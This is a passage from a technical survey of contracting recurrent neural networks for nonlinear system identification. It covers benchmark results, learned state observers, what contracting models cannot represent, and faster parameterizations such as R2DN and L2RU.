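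One remedy is to shorten the simulations. Multiple shooting, which Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, splits the recording into intervals, gives each its own trainable initial state, and requires the simulated state at the end of each interval to match the initial state of the next. This works even for chaotic systems. *Deep Subspace Encoders for Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) also trains on short sections and shows that this can make the loss smoother. Neither method guarantees a stable model.

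Another remedy is to search only among stable models. *Convex Parameterizations and Fidelity Bounds for Nonlinear Identification and Reduced-Order Modelling* (2017) minimizes a convex upper bound on the simulation error over a set of such models. If the bound is zero for some model in the set, the method recovers a perfect model.

With a direct parameterization, gradient descent can minimize the simulation error itself without leaving the stable set. Contraction keeps the slope from growing exponentially, although models with long memory can still be hard to train. For $a=0.999$, the derivative peaks at 368. Contraction also makes the effect of a wrong guess for the initial state fade.

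### The F16 and Wiener-Hammerstein benchmarks

The F16 benchmark comes from a real fighter jet on the ground. A shaker on the wing vibrated the structure with sums of sine waves while three accelerometers measured the response. Revay and colleagues trained on four of the seven experiments, each with 73,728 samples, and tested on the other three, which had different amplitudes.

The Wiener-Hammerstein benchmark consists of voltages from an electronic circuit in which a nonlinear element sits between two linear filters. The training data were two recordings of 8,192 samples with strong noise inside the circuit. The test recordings had no such noise, and one used a sine sweep, a type of input absent from the training data.

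The comparison included a plain recurrent network and an LSTM. All models had about 118,000 trainable parameters on the F16 data and about 42,000 on the circuit data. For the RENs, these counts include the redundant free parameters.

The error measure is the size of the output error divided by the size of the measured output, so a model that always outputs zero scores 100%. The acyclic REN gave these results on the F16:

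| Prescribed bound γ | Largest observed sensitivity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Lowering the bound increased the error more when the bound was already tight. Going from 100 to 60 added 1.3 points of error, while going from 20 to 10 added 4.3. The full REN, which needs a fixed-point solver, had slightly higher errors at every bound.

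With a loose bound or none, the REN had a slightly lower test error than the LSTM. It also improved on the robust RNN, an earlier contracting network from the same group that amounts to a REN with $D_{11}=0$. Without a prescribed bound, the robust RNN had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. Revay and colleagues attribute this improvement to the connections among neurons that $D_{11}$ represents.

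As in the equilibrium-network tests, the observed sensitivities come from a gradient-based search that can miss the worst pair of inputs, so they are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant lies between 8.8 and 10 for the REN with $\gamma=10$, but could be well above 91 for the REN without a prescribed bound.

The observed sensitivity of RENs was typically about 10% of the plain recurrent network's on the F16 data and about 1% on the circuit data. In one F16 test, perturbations of length below 0.05 changed the plain network's output by 980 times their own length and the LSTM's by 290 times. For two RENs with prescribed bounds, the factors were 37 and 8.6. A better search might find larger factors for the standard networks, but the RENs' factors can't exceed their certified bounds, so the RENs would still be less sensitive.

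### Learned observers

An observer is a model that runs alongside a system and estimates its state from measurements. The classical design copies the system's equations and adds a correction based on the latest measurement. For nonlinear systems it is hard to find a correction that works from every initial estimate, and detailed equations can be too slow to evaluate in real time.

Revay and colleagues train a contracting model $\hat x_{t+1}=f_o(\hat x_t,u_t,y_t)$ instead. If the system is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ with measurement $y_t=g(x_t,u_t)$, the observer should satisfy the correctness condition

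$$f_o\big(x,u,g(x,u)\big)=f(x,u)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }u .$$

An observer that starts at the true state then tracks it exactly, so the system's trajectory is also a trajectory of the observer. Because the observer is contracting, all its other trajectories converge to this one.

An observer can be contracting even if the system is unstable. Suppose $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t$ and the sensor measures $y_t=x_t$. The observer $\hat x_{t+1}=0.5\hat x_t+0.6y_t$ is correct because $0.5+0.6=1.1$, and its error halves at every step while the state grows. If the measurement carried no information, correctness would require $f_o=f$, and the observer could be contracting only if the system were contracting too.

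Training needs no long simulations. One samples states and inputs, computes the next state and the measurement from a detailed model, and fits $f_o$ to these one-step examples. The REN parameterization ensures contraction, but the fit is never perfect. Let the one-step error be at most $\rho$, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the contraction metric $P$. Measured with $P$, the estimation error shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ at each step and then grows by at most $\sqrt{c_2}\,\rho$. In ordinary length, it therefore settles to at most

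$$\frac{\rho}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}} .$$

With $\rho=0.01$, $\alpha=0.9$, $c_1=1$ and $c_2=4$, the limit is 0.2, or 20 times the one-step error. With $\alpha=0.99$ it is 2. (Revay and colleagues' own bound is slightly looser, 0.21 in the first case. Their proof omits the term quadratic in the one-step error, but the argument here confirms the result.)

Using the bound requires knowing $\rho$ for every state in the operating region, but training measures the error only at sampled states. The bound also assumes no disturbances or sensor noise.

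Revay and colleagues simulated a reaction-diffusion equation, of a kind that describes combustion, along a rod divided into 51 points. The observer's only inputs were the values at the two ends and a measurement at the midpoint. They trained an acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons on 100,000 time steps. In the test, the true state started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0, and the estimation error quickly decayed to near zero. A second simulation of the equation, also started at 0 but without the measurement, did not converge to the true state, so they concluded that the system is not contracting.

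That conclusion is doubtful for the equation as printed. If two solutions have the same end values, diffusion shrinks the difference between them at a rate of at least $\pi^2\approx9.9$, while the reaction can amplify it at a rate of at most 1/8. Either the simulation used a different scaling, or it ended before the two solutions had converged. The experiment does show that the observer converged much faster than a copy of the system without measurements.

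### Newer estimators and recorded robot data

A recurrent network can also estimate a state without representing it directly. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contracting network whose hidden state $z$ feeds a decoder. Contraction makes $z$ approach a function $T(x)$ of the physical state $x$, whatever its starting value. If $T$ gives different states different values, a decoder can recover $x$.

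They prove that such a decoder exists under four main conditions. The measurement and its first $\ell$ time derivatives must determine the state, the hidden state must have enough dimensions, the network must satisfy a rank condition that almost all networks meet, and it must run fast enough, at a speed set by a gain $\kappa$. The effect of a wrong starting value decays like $\kappa^\ell e^{-\kappa t}$, but the bound on the effect of measurement noise grows like $\kappa^\ell$. For $\ell=3$, doubling $\kappa$ doubles the decay rate and multiplies the noise bound by eight. The theorems do not guarantee that training finds suitable weights.

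In a simulated oscillator with $\ell=3$, the error for each decoder size fell as $\kappa$ increased to about 2, then rose. The main test used recorded data from a mobile robot that drove 27 km in 18 hours through four buildings. The networks had to correct the drift that accumulates when the robot computes its position from wheel and motion sensors. The reference positions came from a laser scanner that the networks could not use at test time. Andrieu and colleagues compared a GRU, a standard gated recurrent network, with a contracting variant. Over five training runs each, the contracting variant was more accurate and its results varied much less.

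After training, the effect of the initial state also faded in the ordinary GRU. In 20 trials, two copies with different initial states and the same input converged. These trials do not guarantee convergence for other inputs.

*BoBDeLaN* combines training in simulation with tests on a real robot arm. Its acyclic REN, with $\gamma=0.5$, estimates how the current payload changes the arm's dynamics, and a controller uses the estimate. In the hardware test, the arm picked up dumbbells of 2 and 3 kg. The comparison was an LSTM behind the same low-pass filter. The table gives errors as a percentage of those of a controller without a learned model:

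| Measure | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 78% | 45% |
| Velocity error | 88% | 149% |
| Torque prediction error | 33% | 62% |
| Velocity error with injected disturbance | 116% | 665% |

The LSTM followed the path more closely in undisturbed runs, but the REN gave smoother motion and handled disturbances far better. The disturbances were at 5 and 10 Hz, and the LSTM was most sensitive near 5 Hz, so the test was particularly hard for it.

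### Stable gated networks in simulation

Gated networks can have stability built in without a matrix inequality. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from a network in which each unit follows

$$h_{t+1}=f_t\tanh(h_t)+i_tc_t .$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $c_t$ depends only on the layer's input. In the original chaos-free network, the gates also depend on $h_t$, so two trajectories with the same input can have different gates. The new decoupled-gate network removes this dependence, so the difference between two trajectories is multiplied by at most $f_t$ at each step. Because the inputs are bounded, $f_t$ stays below a constant less than 1, and the trajectories converge. The inputs to deeper layers therefore converge, so the trajectories in those layers converge too.

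The tests used two simulated industrial processes, a pH reactor and a four-tank system. The score is 100% for a perfect prediction and 0% for always predicting the mean. On the reactor, the decoupled network scored 95.6%, the chaos-free network 96.1%, and an LSTM trained with a stability penalty 96.5%. On the tanks, the decoupled network averaged 92.6% and the chaos-free network 94.0%. A GRU trained with a stability penalty had scored 97.0% in earlier work, but on different data from the same system.

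### Stability and generalization

Revay and colleagues cite ample empirical evidence that stability and Lipschitz bounds improve generalization, meaning accuracy on data not used in training. Their own F16 results support only part of this claim. The contracting REN did slightly better than the LSTM on test data, but every tightening of the Lipschitz bound raised the test error. The REN and LSTM also differ in more than stability, and the older contracting network had a much higher error than the REN. We can't attribute the REN's advantage to contraction because the comparison didn't include an unconstrained REN.

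The comparison by De Carli and colleagues better isolates the effect of the guarantee, since their two networks differ only in the gates' dependence on the state. The network with guaranteed stability did 0.5 to 1.5 points worse. The robot data of Andrieu and colleagues are the best evidence in favor of the guarantee, but their contracting network also differs from a GRU in its update rule. The evidence for robustness is stronger. On both the F16 data and the robot arm, bounded RENs reacted much less to disturbances.

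Most of these benchmarks also favored stable models, because airframe vibrations die out, old inputs to a filter circuit stop affecting its output, and tank levels settle. Restricting the search to contracting models therefore excluded many models, most of them bad.

Requiring the model to be stable would exclude the right model if the system itself is unstable. Data from an unstable system can usually be collected only while a controller stabilizes it. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the closed loop to be stable rather than the model. The method trains a stable network $S$ and connects it to a copy of the known controller in a way that cancels the controller's effect.

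Suppose the system is $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ and the controller applies $u_t=-1.5x_t+r_t$, where $r_t$ is a test signal. The loop $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+r_t$ is stable, so a stable model $S$ can learn it. Substituting $r_t=u_t+1.5x_t$ then recovers the unstable system. If the controller is stable and has a Lipschitz bound, every stable $S$ gives a model that the controller stabilizes, and every system that the controller stabilizes corresponds to some stable $S$.

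In a simulated test on an unstable system with one state, this method recovered the dynamics, while networks without the guarantee diverged despite having more capacity. For nonlinear systems, measurement noise still biases the fit, but the bias shrinks with the square of the noise. Meroi and colleagues also give a probabilistic bound on the error for new recordings made under the same conditions. The bound applies to a model drawn from an ideal distribution that their training only approximates, and it does not cover other kinds of input.

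## What a contracting model cannot represent

In a contracting model, any two trajectories with the same input must approach each other at least as fast as $\beta\alpha^t$ with $\alpha<1$. The model therefore cannot reproduce a system whose trajectories do not converge in this way, such as one that is unstable without its controller.

### Exclusions that follow from the definition

Under a constant input, the same map $F$ takes each state to the next. After $N$ steps, two states are at most $\beta\alpha^N$ times as far apart as they were at the start. For large $N$ this factor is below 1, so by Banach's theorem the $N$-step map $F^N$ has exactly one fixed point $x^*$. Since $F^N(F(x^*))=F(F^N(x^*))=F(x^*)$, $F(x^*)$ is also a fixed point of $F^N$, and uniqueness gives $F(x^*)=x^*$. Every trajectory converges to this equilibrium, so under a constant input the model cannot represent a second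 equilibrium, sustained oscillation or chaos.

The proof for oscillations is even shorter. *Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stable Limit Cycles via Convex Optimization* (Manchester, Tobenkin and Wang, 2011) gives it for differential equations. If a system repeats a motion forever, the same motion started a little later is also a trajectory. The two trajectories stay out of step, so they never converge.

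If the input has period $T$, the fixed-point argument applies to the map over one period. The model then settles to a single response that repeats every $T$ steps. It cannot respond with twice the period of its input, as a playground swing does when the rider stands and squats twice during each back-and-forth swing.

Contraction also limits memory. If two input sequences agree from time $s$ onward, then

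$$\|x^a_t-x^b_t\|\ \le\ \beta\,\alpha^{t-s}\,\|x^a_s-x^b_s\| ,$$

so every contracting model has fading memory. An integrator $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ lacks it, because a single pulse shifts its state permanently. The contracting model $x_{t+1}=0.999x_t+u_t$ loses half of the shift in 693 steps. Under a constant input of 1 it levels off at 1,000, while the integrator grows forever. Storing a bit fails in the same way, since the states after a "set" pulse and a "reset" pulse converge once the inputs agree. A rate close to 1 can delay the loss but not prevent it.

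These exclusions cover many physical systems. A magnetized piece of iron and a bistable memory circuit each have two resting states under the same input. A pole balanced upright moves away from its equilibrium at the slightest disturbance. *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle* (Manchester and Slotine, 2012) lists robot locomotion, phase-locked loops, vortex shedding from aircraft wings and combustion oscillations as engineering systems with periodic motion. *k-Contraction* (Wu, Kanevskiy and Margaliot, 2020) notes that epidemic models typically have at least two equilibria, one without the disease and one where it persists. Hopfield networks, which serve as associative memories, need multiple equilibria because they store each pattern as one. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022)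 cites conditions under which a Hopfield network of $n$ neurons has $3^n$ equilibria.

### A network with two stable states

The recurrent network $x_{t+1}=\tanh(2x_t)$ has one neuron and three equilibria, at 0 and at about ±0.957. The slope at 0 is 2, so nearby states move away from it. At the other two equilibria the slope is 0.17, so nearby states approach them. Every positive starting state leads to +0.957 and every negative one to −0.957. With a weight of −2 instead of 2, the network ends up alternating between +0.957 and −0.957 from any nonzero starting state.

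Suppose we fit a contracting model to two recordings of this network, one started at 1 and the other at −1. The model's two trajectories converge whatever their initial states, and if its output map is continuous, its predictions converge too. But the true values stay 1.915 apart, so the common prediction $\hat y$ is at least about 0.957 away from one of them, no matter how many neurons or recordings we add.

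Writing $c$ for 0.957, the average squared error over the two recordings is eventually

$$\tfrac12\big[(\hat y-c)^2+(\hat y+c)^2\big]=\hat y^2+c^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\hat y=0$. The best long-run prediction is thus the unstable equilibrium, where the real network never stays. If nine recordings in ten ended at +0.957, the best prediction would be their average, 0.766, which is not an equilibrium at all.

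### What training does with such data

Manchester, Tobenkin and Wang's neuron experiment shows this averaging on real data. They injected current into a living rat neuron in three increasing steps, and the neuron fired faster at each step. They then fitted three-state models to its voltage. The model with guaranteed incremental stability settled to a constant at each current level, roughly the average voltage. A model fitted without a stability constraint followed the spikes at first and then diverged sharply.

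A contracting model's error can be too small to notice in short training windows. Suppose the two-state network rests at ±0.957 and the model is $x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t$, started at the correct value. With $\alpha=0.999$, its error is 1% after 10 steps, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Revay and colleagues trained their F16 models on sequences of 1,024 steps, and a model with $\alpha=0.99999$ would be off by only 1% by the end of such a sequence. If training restarts the model from a correct state in every window, the error doesn't carry over from one window to the next. A fitted rate that moves closer to 1 as the windows get longer is a warning sign, although a stable system with slow dynamics can cause this too. Simulating far beyond the training length from several initial states is a better test.

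Hysteresis, in which the output depends on whether the input is rising or falling, can be just as misleading. The model $x_{t+1}=0.99x_t+0.01u_t$ lags behind a steadily changing input. If the input changes by $r$ per step, the state trails it by $100r$, so raising and then lowering the input traces a loop that looks like hysteresis. Halving the input's speed halves this lag, whereas a magnet's loop remains however slowly the field changes, so telling lag from hysteresis requires data recorded at more than one speed.

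### Contraction, the metric and the matrix inequality

The limits above come from contraction itself, so no choice of weights can remove them. RENs are restricted further because they require a constant metric $P$ and a matrix inequality that is sufficient but not necessary for contraction.

To see the effect of the metric, take a system with a hidden coordinate $z$ and the state $x$:

$$z_{t+1}=0.5z_t+u_t,\qquad x_t=z_t+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_t).$$

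Distances in $z$ halve at every step, and distances in $x$ are between one and four times the corresponding distances in $z$, so the system is contracting in both coordinates. But the input 2 moves $x=-2$ and $x=-1$ to 4 and 6, doubling the distance between them. As with the earlier two-neuron model without input, we can prove contraction in $x$ with a state-dependent metric but not with a constant one. The metric here counts each unit of length above zero as a quarter of a unit.

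The inequality can also reject a harmless model. The network

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t))$$

is at zero after one step from any starting state. But the inequality has no solution for these weights, because it must also cover $\sigma(v)=v$, which gives the unstable model $x_{t+1}=-2x_t$. Revay and colleagues note that richer multipliers are available if the signals only have to stay bounded, but these multipliers are not valid for contraction.

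Neither restriction necessarily excludes an input-output behavior. In the metric example, a REN can use $z$ as its state and compute $x$ as an output. The rejected network has the same input-output behavior as a model with all weights zero. More generally, Wang, Barbara and colleagues proved that large enough RENs can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound, for inputs of limited size. The metric and the inequality may therefore require more states or neurons, but adding more of either cannot give a contracting model a second equilibrium. The metric matters more when the states have a fixed physical meaning, as in an observer whose state is the estimate.

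### The cost of leaving the Euclidean norm

Kuang and Lin (2026) worked out exactly what one choice of norm excludes for differential equations in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*. They study weak contraction, which only requires that distances between solutions never grow. They measure distance by the sum of the entries' magnitudes (the 1-norm) or by the largest magnitude (the ∞-norm), after an invertible linear change of coordinates.

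Consider the linear system $\dot x=Ax$ with two states, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$ and $A$ is diagonalizable with eigenvalues $a\pm bi$. A weighted Euclidean norm can prove weak contraction whenever $a\le0$. The weighted 1-norm and ∞-norm can do so only if

$$|b|\le-a .$$

To derive this for the 1-norm, let $C$ be the matrix $A$ in the new coordinates. Distances never grow if and only if $c_{11}\le-|c_{21}|$ and $c_{22}\le-|c_{12}|$. Multiplying these gives $|c_{12}c_{21}|\le c_{11}c_{22}$. The determinant is then

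$$a^2+b^2=c_{11}c_{22}-c_{12}c_{21}\le2c_{11}c_{22}\le2a^2 ,$$

where the last step uses $c_{11}+c_{22}=2a$ and the inequality between the two means. Therefore $b^2\le a^2$.

A mass on a spring with a damper meets the condition only if its damping ratio is at least 0.707. At that ratio, the motion loses 99.8% of its amplitude in each cycle, so the two norms exclude any such system that visibly rings.

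Adding states relaxes the limit. The three-state system

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+x_3,\qquad \dot x_3=-x_3-x_1$$

is weakly contracting in the ∞-norm, and two of its eigenvalues are $-0.5\pm0.866i$, for which $|b|$ is 1.73 times $-a$. Kuang and Lin leave the general rule for higher dimensions open.

Contraction takes less computation to check in the 1-norm or ∞-norm than in the Euclidean norm. For layers of width $d$, the 1-norm and ∞-norm need only column or row sums, which take about $d^2$ operations, whereas spectral norms take about $d^3$ and semidefinite programs roughly $d^{3.5}$. The 1-norm and ∞-norm suit some systems, such as a model of how opinions spread through a network, but usually not mechanical systems. Kuang and Lin attribute this to symmetry. Rotation leaves both the laws of mechanics and the Euclidean norm unchanged, but the 1-norm and ∞-norm stay the same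 only when coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped.

### Slow expansion and contraction on a region

The simplest way to represent more systems is to allow a rate $\alpha$ above 1, as the REN parameterization can. For example, the model $x_{t+1}=\tanh(1.05x_t)$ expands distances by at most 5% per step and has two stable states, near ±0.37. The guarantee still limits sensitivity over a fixed number of steps, but at 5% per step it allows a difference to grow 132-fold in 100 steps. It no longer implies a unique equilibrium or a Lipschitz bound for all time.

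Another option is to require contraction only on a region that trajectories cannot leave. For $\tanh(2x)$, the states from 0.5 upward form such a region, because the slope there is at most 0.84 and the next state is at least 0.76. If we add an input $u_t$ to the right-hand side, the state stays in the region as long as $u_t$ never falls below −0.26. A more negative input can push the state out of the region, where contraction is no longer guaranteed.

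*Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) builds neural differential equations that contract on a region in this sense, but it assumes trajectories stay in that region. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) learns a state-dependent metric instead. It sets $M(x)=\mu I+R(x)^\top R(x)$, where $R$ is a neural network, so $M$ is positive definite for all weights. Contraction must still be verified separately, and the size of the region where verification will succeed is unknown in advance.

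### Convergence to an orbit

For walking gaits and other stable oscillations, one can require contraction only across the direction of motion. Manchester and Slotine call this transverse contraction. Take a point that circles the origin with radius $r$ and angle $\theta$:

$$\dot r=r(1-r^2),\qquad \dot\theta=1 .$$

On the ring between $r=0.6$ and $r=2$, differences in radius shrink and every trajectory approaches the unit circle. Differences in angle never change, so two trajectories that start a quarter turn apart stay a quarter turn apart.

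Manchester and Slotine's theorem covers any compact, connected region that trajectories enter but never leave. If differences between trajectories perpendicular to the motion, as measured by the metric, shrink at a fixed rate, then all trajectories in the region converge to one limit cycle or one equilibrium. The proof speeds up or slows down one trajectory so that it stays level with another. Following the motion from a cross-section back to itself then gives a contracting map, which has a single fixed point by Banach's theorem.

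A transverse condition does not constrain the phase. In the neuron experiment, a model fitted with this condition reproduced the spike patterns well, but most spikes came slightly early or late. An ordinary simulation error would penalize these shifts heavily, so the fitting method compares the curves after adjusting time. When the input varies, even a perfect model can react differently from the real neuron if it is at the wrong phase. The 2011 method also imposed its condition only at the recorded data points, so the fit did not prove that the model has a stable cycle. *Stabilizing Dynamic Systems through Neural Network Learning* (2024) builds a transverse condition into a neural model to ensure that it has only one limit cycle.

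### Shrinking areas instead of distances

Wu and colleagues call a system $k$-contractive if it shrinks $k$-dimensional volumes exponentially. For $k=1$ the volumes are lengths, which gives ordinary contraction. For $k=2$ they are areas, so distances may grow in one direction if they shrink faster in the others. A sufficient condition for $k=2$ is that the two largest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$ always sum to less than some fixed negative number, where $J$ is the system's Jacobian.

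The following system passes the test and has two stable states:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+\tanh(2x_1),\qquad \dot x_2=-2x_2 .$$

The derivative of the first equation is at most 1 and that of the second is −2, so their sum never exceeds −1. The equilibria are again at $x_1=0$ and $x_1\approx\pm0.957$.

*Compound matrices in systems and control theory* (2022) describes Muldowney's theorem that every bounded trajectory of a time-invariant 2-contractive system converges to an equilibrium, though different trajectories may converge to different equilibria. Sustained oscillation is therefore still impossible. A periodic orbit is a closed loop that the dynamics carry onto itself, so a surface stretched across the loop would always have the same boundary, and its area could not shrink to zero as 2-contraction requires. *Generalized Lyapunov conditions for k-contraction* (2023) gives further conditions under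 which every trajectory converges to either an equilibrium or a limit cycle.

2-contraction alone does not guarantee bounded trajectories, so boundedness must be proved separately. For example, the system $\dot x_1=3x_1,\ \dot x_2=-4x_2$ shrinks areas, but almost every trajectory diverges. 2-contraction alone also guarantees neither fading memory nor a Lipschitz bound, because the final state can depend on the initial state.

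Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, build boundedness into the model instead, with the form

$$\dot x=f(x)\,\big(x-g(x,u)\big),$$

where the product is entry by entry, $f$ is negative and $g$ always lies in a chosen bounded set. If the set is a box, the state cannot leave it, and the model can have several equilibria, wherever $x=g(x,u)$. They describe this as guaranteed trajectory stability, but the form does not ensure convergence. With $F$ for the circular motion above and a small $\delta>0$, the choice $g=x+\delta F$ and $f=-1/\delta$ reproduces that oscillation inside a square. The authors avoid this case by considering only systems that they do not expect to oscillate or become chaotic under constant input.

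### Coordinate changes and measurements

A learned change of coordinates can remove the restriction to a constant metric. Manchester and Slotine point out that it is often easier to find a matrix $\Theta(x)$ that transforms small differences between states than a change of coordinates for the whole state space. The metric is then $\Theta(x)^\top\Theta(x)$. But an invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of equilibria, so it cannot turn a bistable system into a contracting one, which has at most one equilibrium.

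Measurements can get around that limit, because contraction compares only trajectories with the same input. An observer receives different measurements from a system near +0.957 than from one near −0.957, so its estimates may differ forever. For the two-state network with measurement $y_t=x_t$, one such observer is

$$\hat x_{t+1}=0.5\,\hat x_t+\tanh(2y_t)-0.5\,y_t .$$

*Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) presents an observer that combines measurements with a learned coordinate map. The observer's internal dynamics are a continuous-time recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which is contracting by design.

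Such a model needs a new measurement at every step. To predict further ahead, it would have to use its own estimate $\hat x_t$ in place of $y_t$. The two linear terms then cancel, which leaves $\hat x_{t+1}=\tanh(2\hat x_t)$, and the model is no longer contracting.

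## Faster and continuous-time models with built-in bounds

A general REN has to solve an implicit equation at every time step, and even an acyclic one computes its neurons one after another, then goes back through them in reverse order during training. Graphics processors are fast only when they do many operations at once, so this sequential computation leaves most of their capacity idle. The REN parameterization also allows only two patterns for the neuron matrix $D_{11}$, full or strictly lower triangular. In both cases, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of neurons, and there is no obvious way to arrange the neurons as a convolution.

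### A deep network in the loop

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, removed the direct path from the neurons' outputs back to their inputs by setting $D_{11}=0$. They then replaced the layer of activations with a whole deep network $\phi$:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1}&=Ax_t+B_1w_t+B_2u_t+b_x,\\
v_t&=C_1x_t+D_{12}u_t+b_v,\\
y_t&=C_2x_t+D_{21}w_t+D_{22}u_t+b_y,\\
w_t&=\phi(v_t).
\end{aligned}$$

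The network $\phi$ only needs a Lipschitz bound of 1, so it can consist of sandwich layers, convolutions or a suitably bounded transformer. For a feedforward $\phi$, the R2DN is still a REN, whose $D_{11}$ has the weight matrices of $\phi$ just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An $L$-layer $\phi$ can have about $\sqrt L$ times as many neurons as an equilibrium layer with the same number of parameters.

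The proof of contraction separates the two parts. For two trajectories with the same input, it is enough that

$$V_{t+1}-V_t\ <\ \|\Delta w_t\|^2-\|\Delta v_t\|^2 ,$$

because $\phi$ never increases distances and the right-hand side is therefore never positive. This condition involves only the linear part. It holds for some quadratic $V$ exactly when the linear part is stable and its gain from $w$ to $v$ is below 1, so this is a small-gain argument.

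The parameterization resembles that of a stable linear system. Take free matrices $X$, $Y$, $\tilde B_1$ and $C_1$, form

$$H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I+\begin{bmatrix}C_1^\top C_1&0\\0&\tilde B_1\tilde B_1^\top\end{bmatrix},$$

and set

$$E=\tfrac12(H_{11}+H_{22}+Y-Y^\top),\qquad A=E^{-1}H_{21},\qquad B_1=E^{-1}\tilde B_1 .$$

For one state, let $X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and let $\tilde B_1=C_1=1$. Then $E=2$, and without input and biases the model is $x_{t+1}=0.25x_t+0.5\,\phi(x_t)$. Its linear part has gain $0.5/0.75\approx0.67$. Raising $\tilde B_1$ and $C_1$ to 10 raises $E$ to 101, so the gain only grows to 0.995. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the formula can produce every linear part that meets the condition.

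### The small-gain condition when both parts are trainable

A fixed $\phi$ would make the condition restrictive. Suppose $\phi$ applies one activation to each of two channels, and the linear part carries $w_1$ to $v_2$ with gain 10 and $w_2$ to $v_1$ with gain 0.05. The gain around the loop is 0.5, but the linear part as a whole has gain 10 and fails the test. Multiplying $v_1$ and $w_1$ by 15 changes the two gains to 0.67 and 0.75, so the linear part passes. The model stays the same if the first activation becomes $15\,\sigma(v/15)$, which is still slope-restricted. Barbara and colleagues use this argument with general invertible matrices in place of the factor 15. Training can find such a rescaling because it adjusts both the linear part and $\phi$.

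Training can also change how a model is split between its linear part and its network. The earlier model $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t-1.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t)=-0.9\,|x_t|$ fails the small-gain test when written with ReLU, because its linear part has gain 18. But a two-neuron sandwich network can represent the absolute value with Lipschitz bound 1. The linear part then has gain 0.9, so the model passes the test.

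A prescribed Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ from $u$ to $y$ adds a joint condition on $D_{12}$, $D_{21}$ and $D_{22}$. Barbara and colleagues found no simple direct parameterization of all three, so they set $D_{22}=0$. The condition then splits into

$$D_{12}^\top D_{12}\prec\gamma I,\qquad D_{21}^\top D_{21}\prec\gamma I ,$$

and Cayley transforms supply both matrices. The current input can still affect the current output, but only through $\phi$. If $\phi$ is a residual network, which adds its input to its output, this path can be close to linear. Barbara and colleagues warn that the restriction may still make the model less expressive when $\gamma$ is small.

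### Timings and accuracy

The tests compared contracting R2DNs, with $\phi$ made of sandwich layers, to acyclic RENs with similar numbers of parameters. Two tasks were the F16 and observer problems described earlier, and the third was feedback control of a linear system. The image classifiers read one pixel per time step and gave their answer after the last one. The table shows inference times on a graphics processor:

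| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 identification, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 |
| Observer, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 |
| Control, per step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 |

The REN's computation time per pixel was roughly proportional to its number of neurons. It took 287 µs with 152 neurons on MNIST and 153 µs with 78 neurons on CIFAR-10, or about 2 µs per neuron in both cases. The R2DN took about 10.5 µs per pixel on both datasets. The gap may be smaller on a CPU, because computing the REN's neurons in sequence wastes less of a CPU's capacity.

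Accuracy was similar on most tasks. The R2DN did slightly worse on the F16 data and CIFAR-10, and better as an observer. In a separate test, Barbara and colleagues fitted one-state models to a scalar function and measured expressiveness as the inverse of the error. As this measure increased, the time to compute gradients rose about 5.5 times faster for RENs than for R2DNs. None of the tests prescribed a Lipschitz bound, so the effect of $D_{22}=0$ on accuracy is unknown.

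The number of parameters in the R2DN's linear part still grows with the square of the number of states. Barbara and colleagues suggested using a low-rank $X$ or many small linear systems in parallel, but tested neither.

### Linear recurrences that run in parallel

An R2DN must also process the time steps in order, because each state depends nonlinearly on the previous one. A linear recurrence $h_{k+1}=Ah_k+Bd_k$ avoids this. Two steps combine into one of the same form,

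$$h_{k+2}=A^2h_k+(ABd_k+Bd_{k+1}),$$

so a processor can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on. This method, the parallel scan, needs a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. It works best with a diagonal $A$, whose powers take little computation.

Deep state-space models use this by placing all memory in linear recurrences and all nonlinearity in static functions between them. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, gave such a model a prescribed L2 gain. After a linear encoder $E$, layer $i$ computes

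$$y_i=\mu_i\big(g_i(y_{i-1})\big)+y_{i-1},$$

where $g_i$ is a linear system, called the core, that starts from state zero, and $\mu_i$ is a static function with $\mu_i(0)=0$. A linear decoder $H$ follows the last layer. If the core has gain $\gamma_i$ and the static function has Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$, the layer's gain is at most $1+\gamma_i\zeta_i$. Multiplying these factors with the norms of $E$ and $H$ bounds the whole model, and scaling $H$ sets that product to the chosen value.

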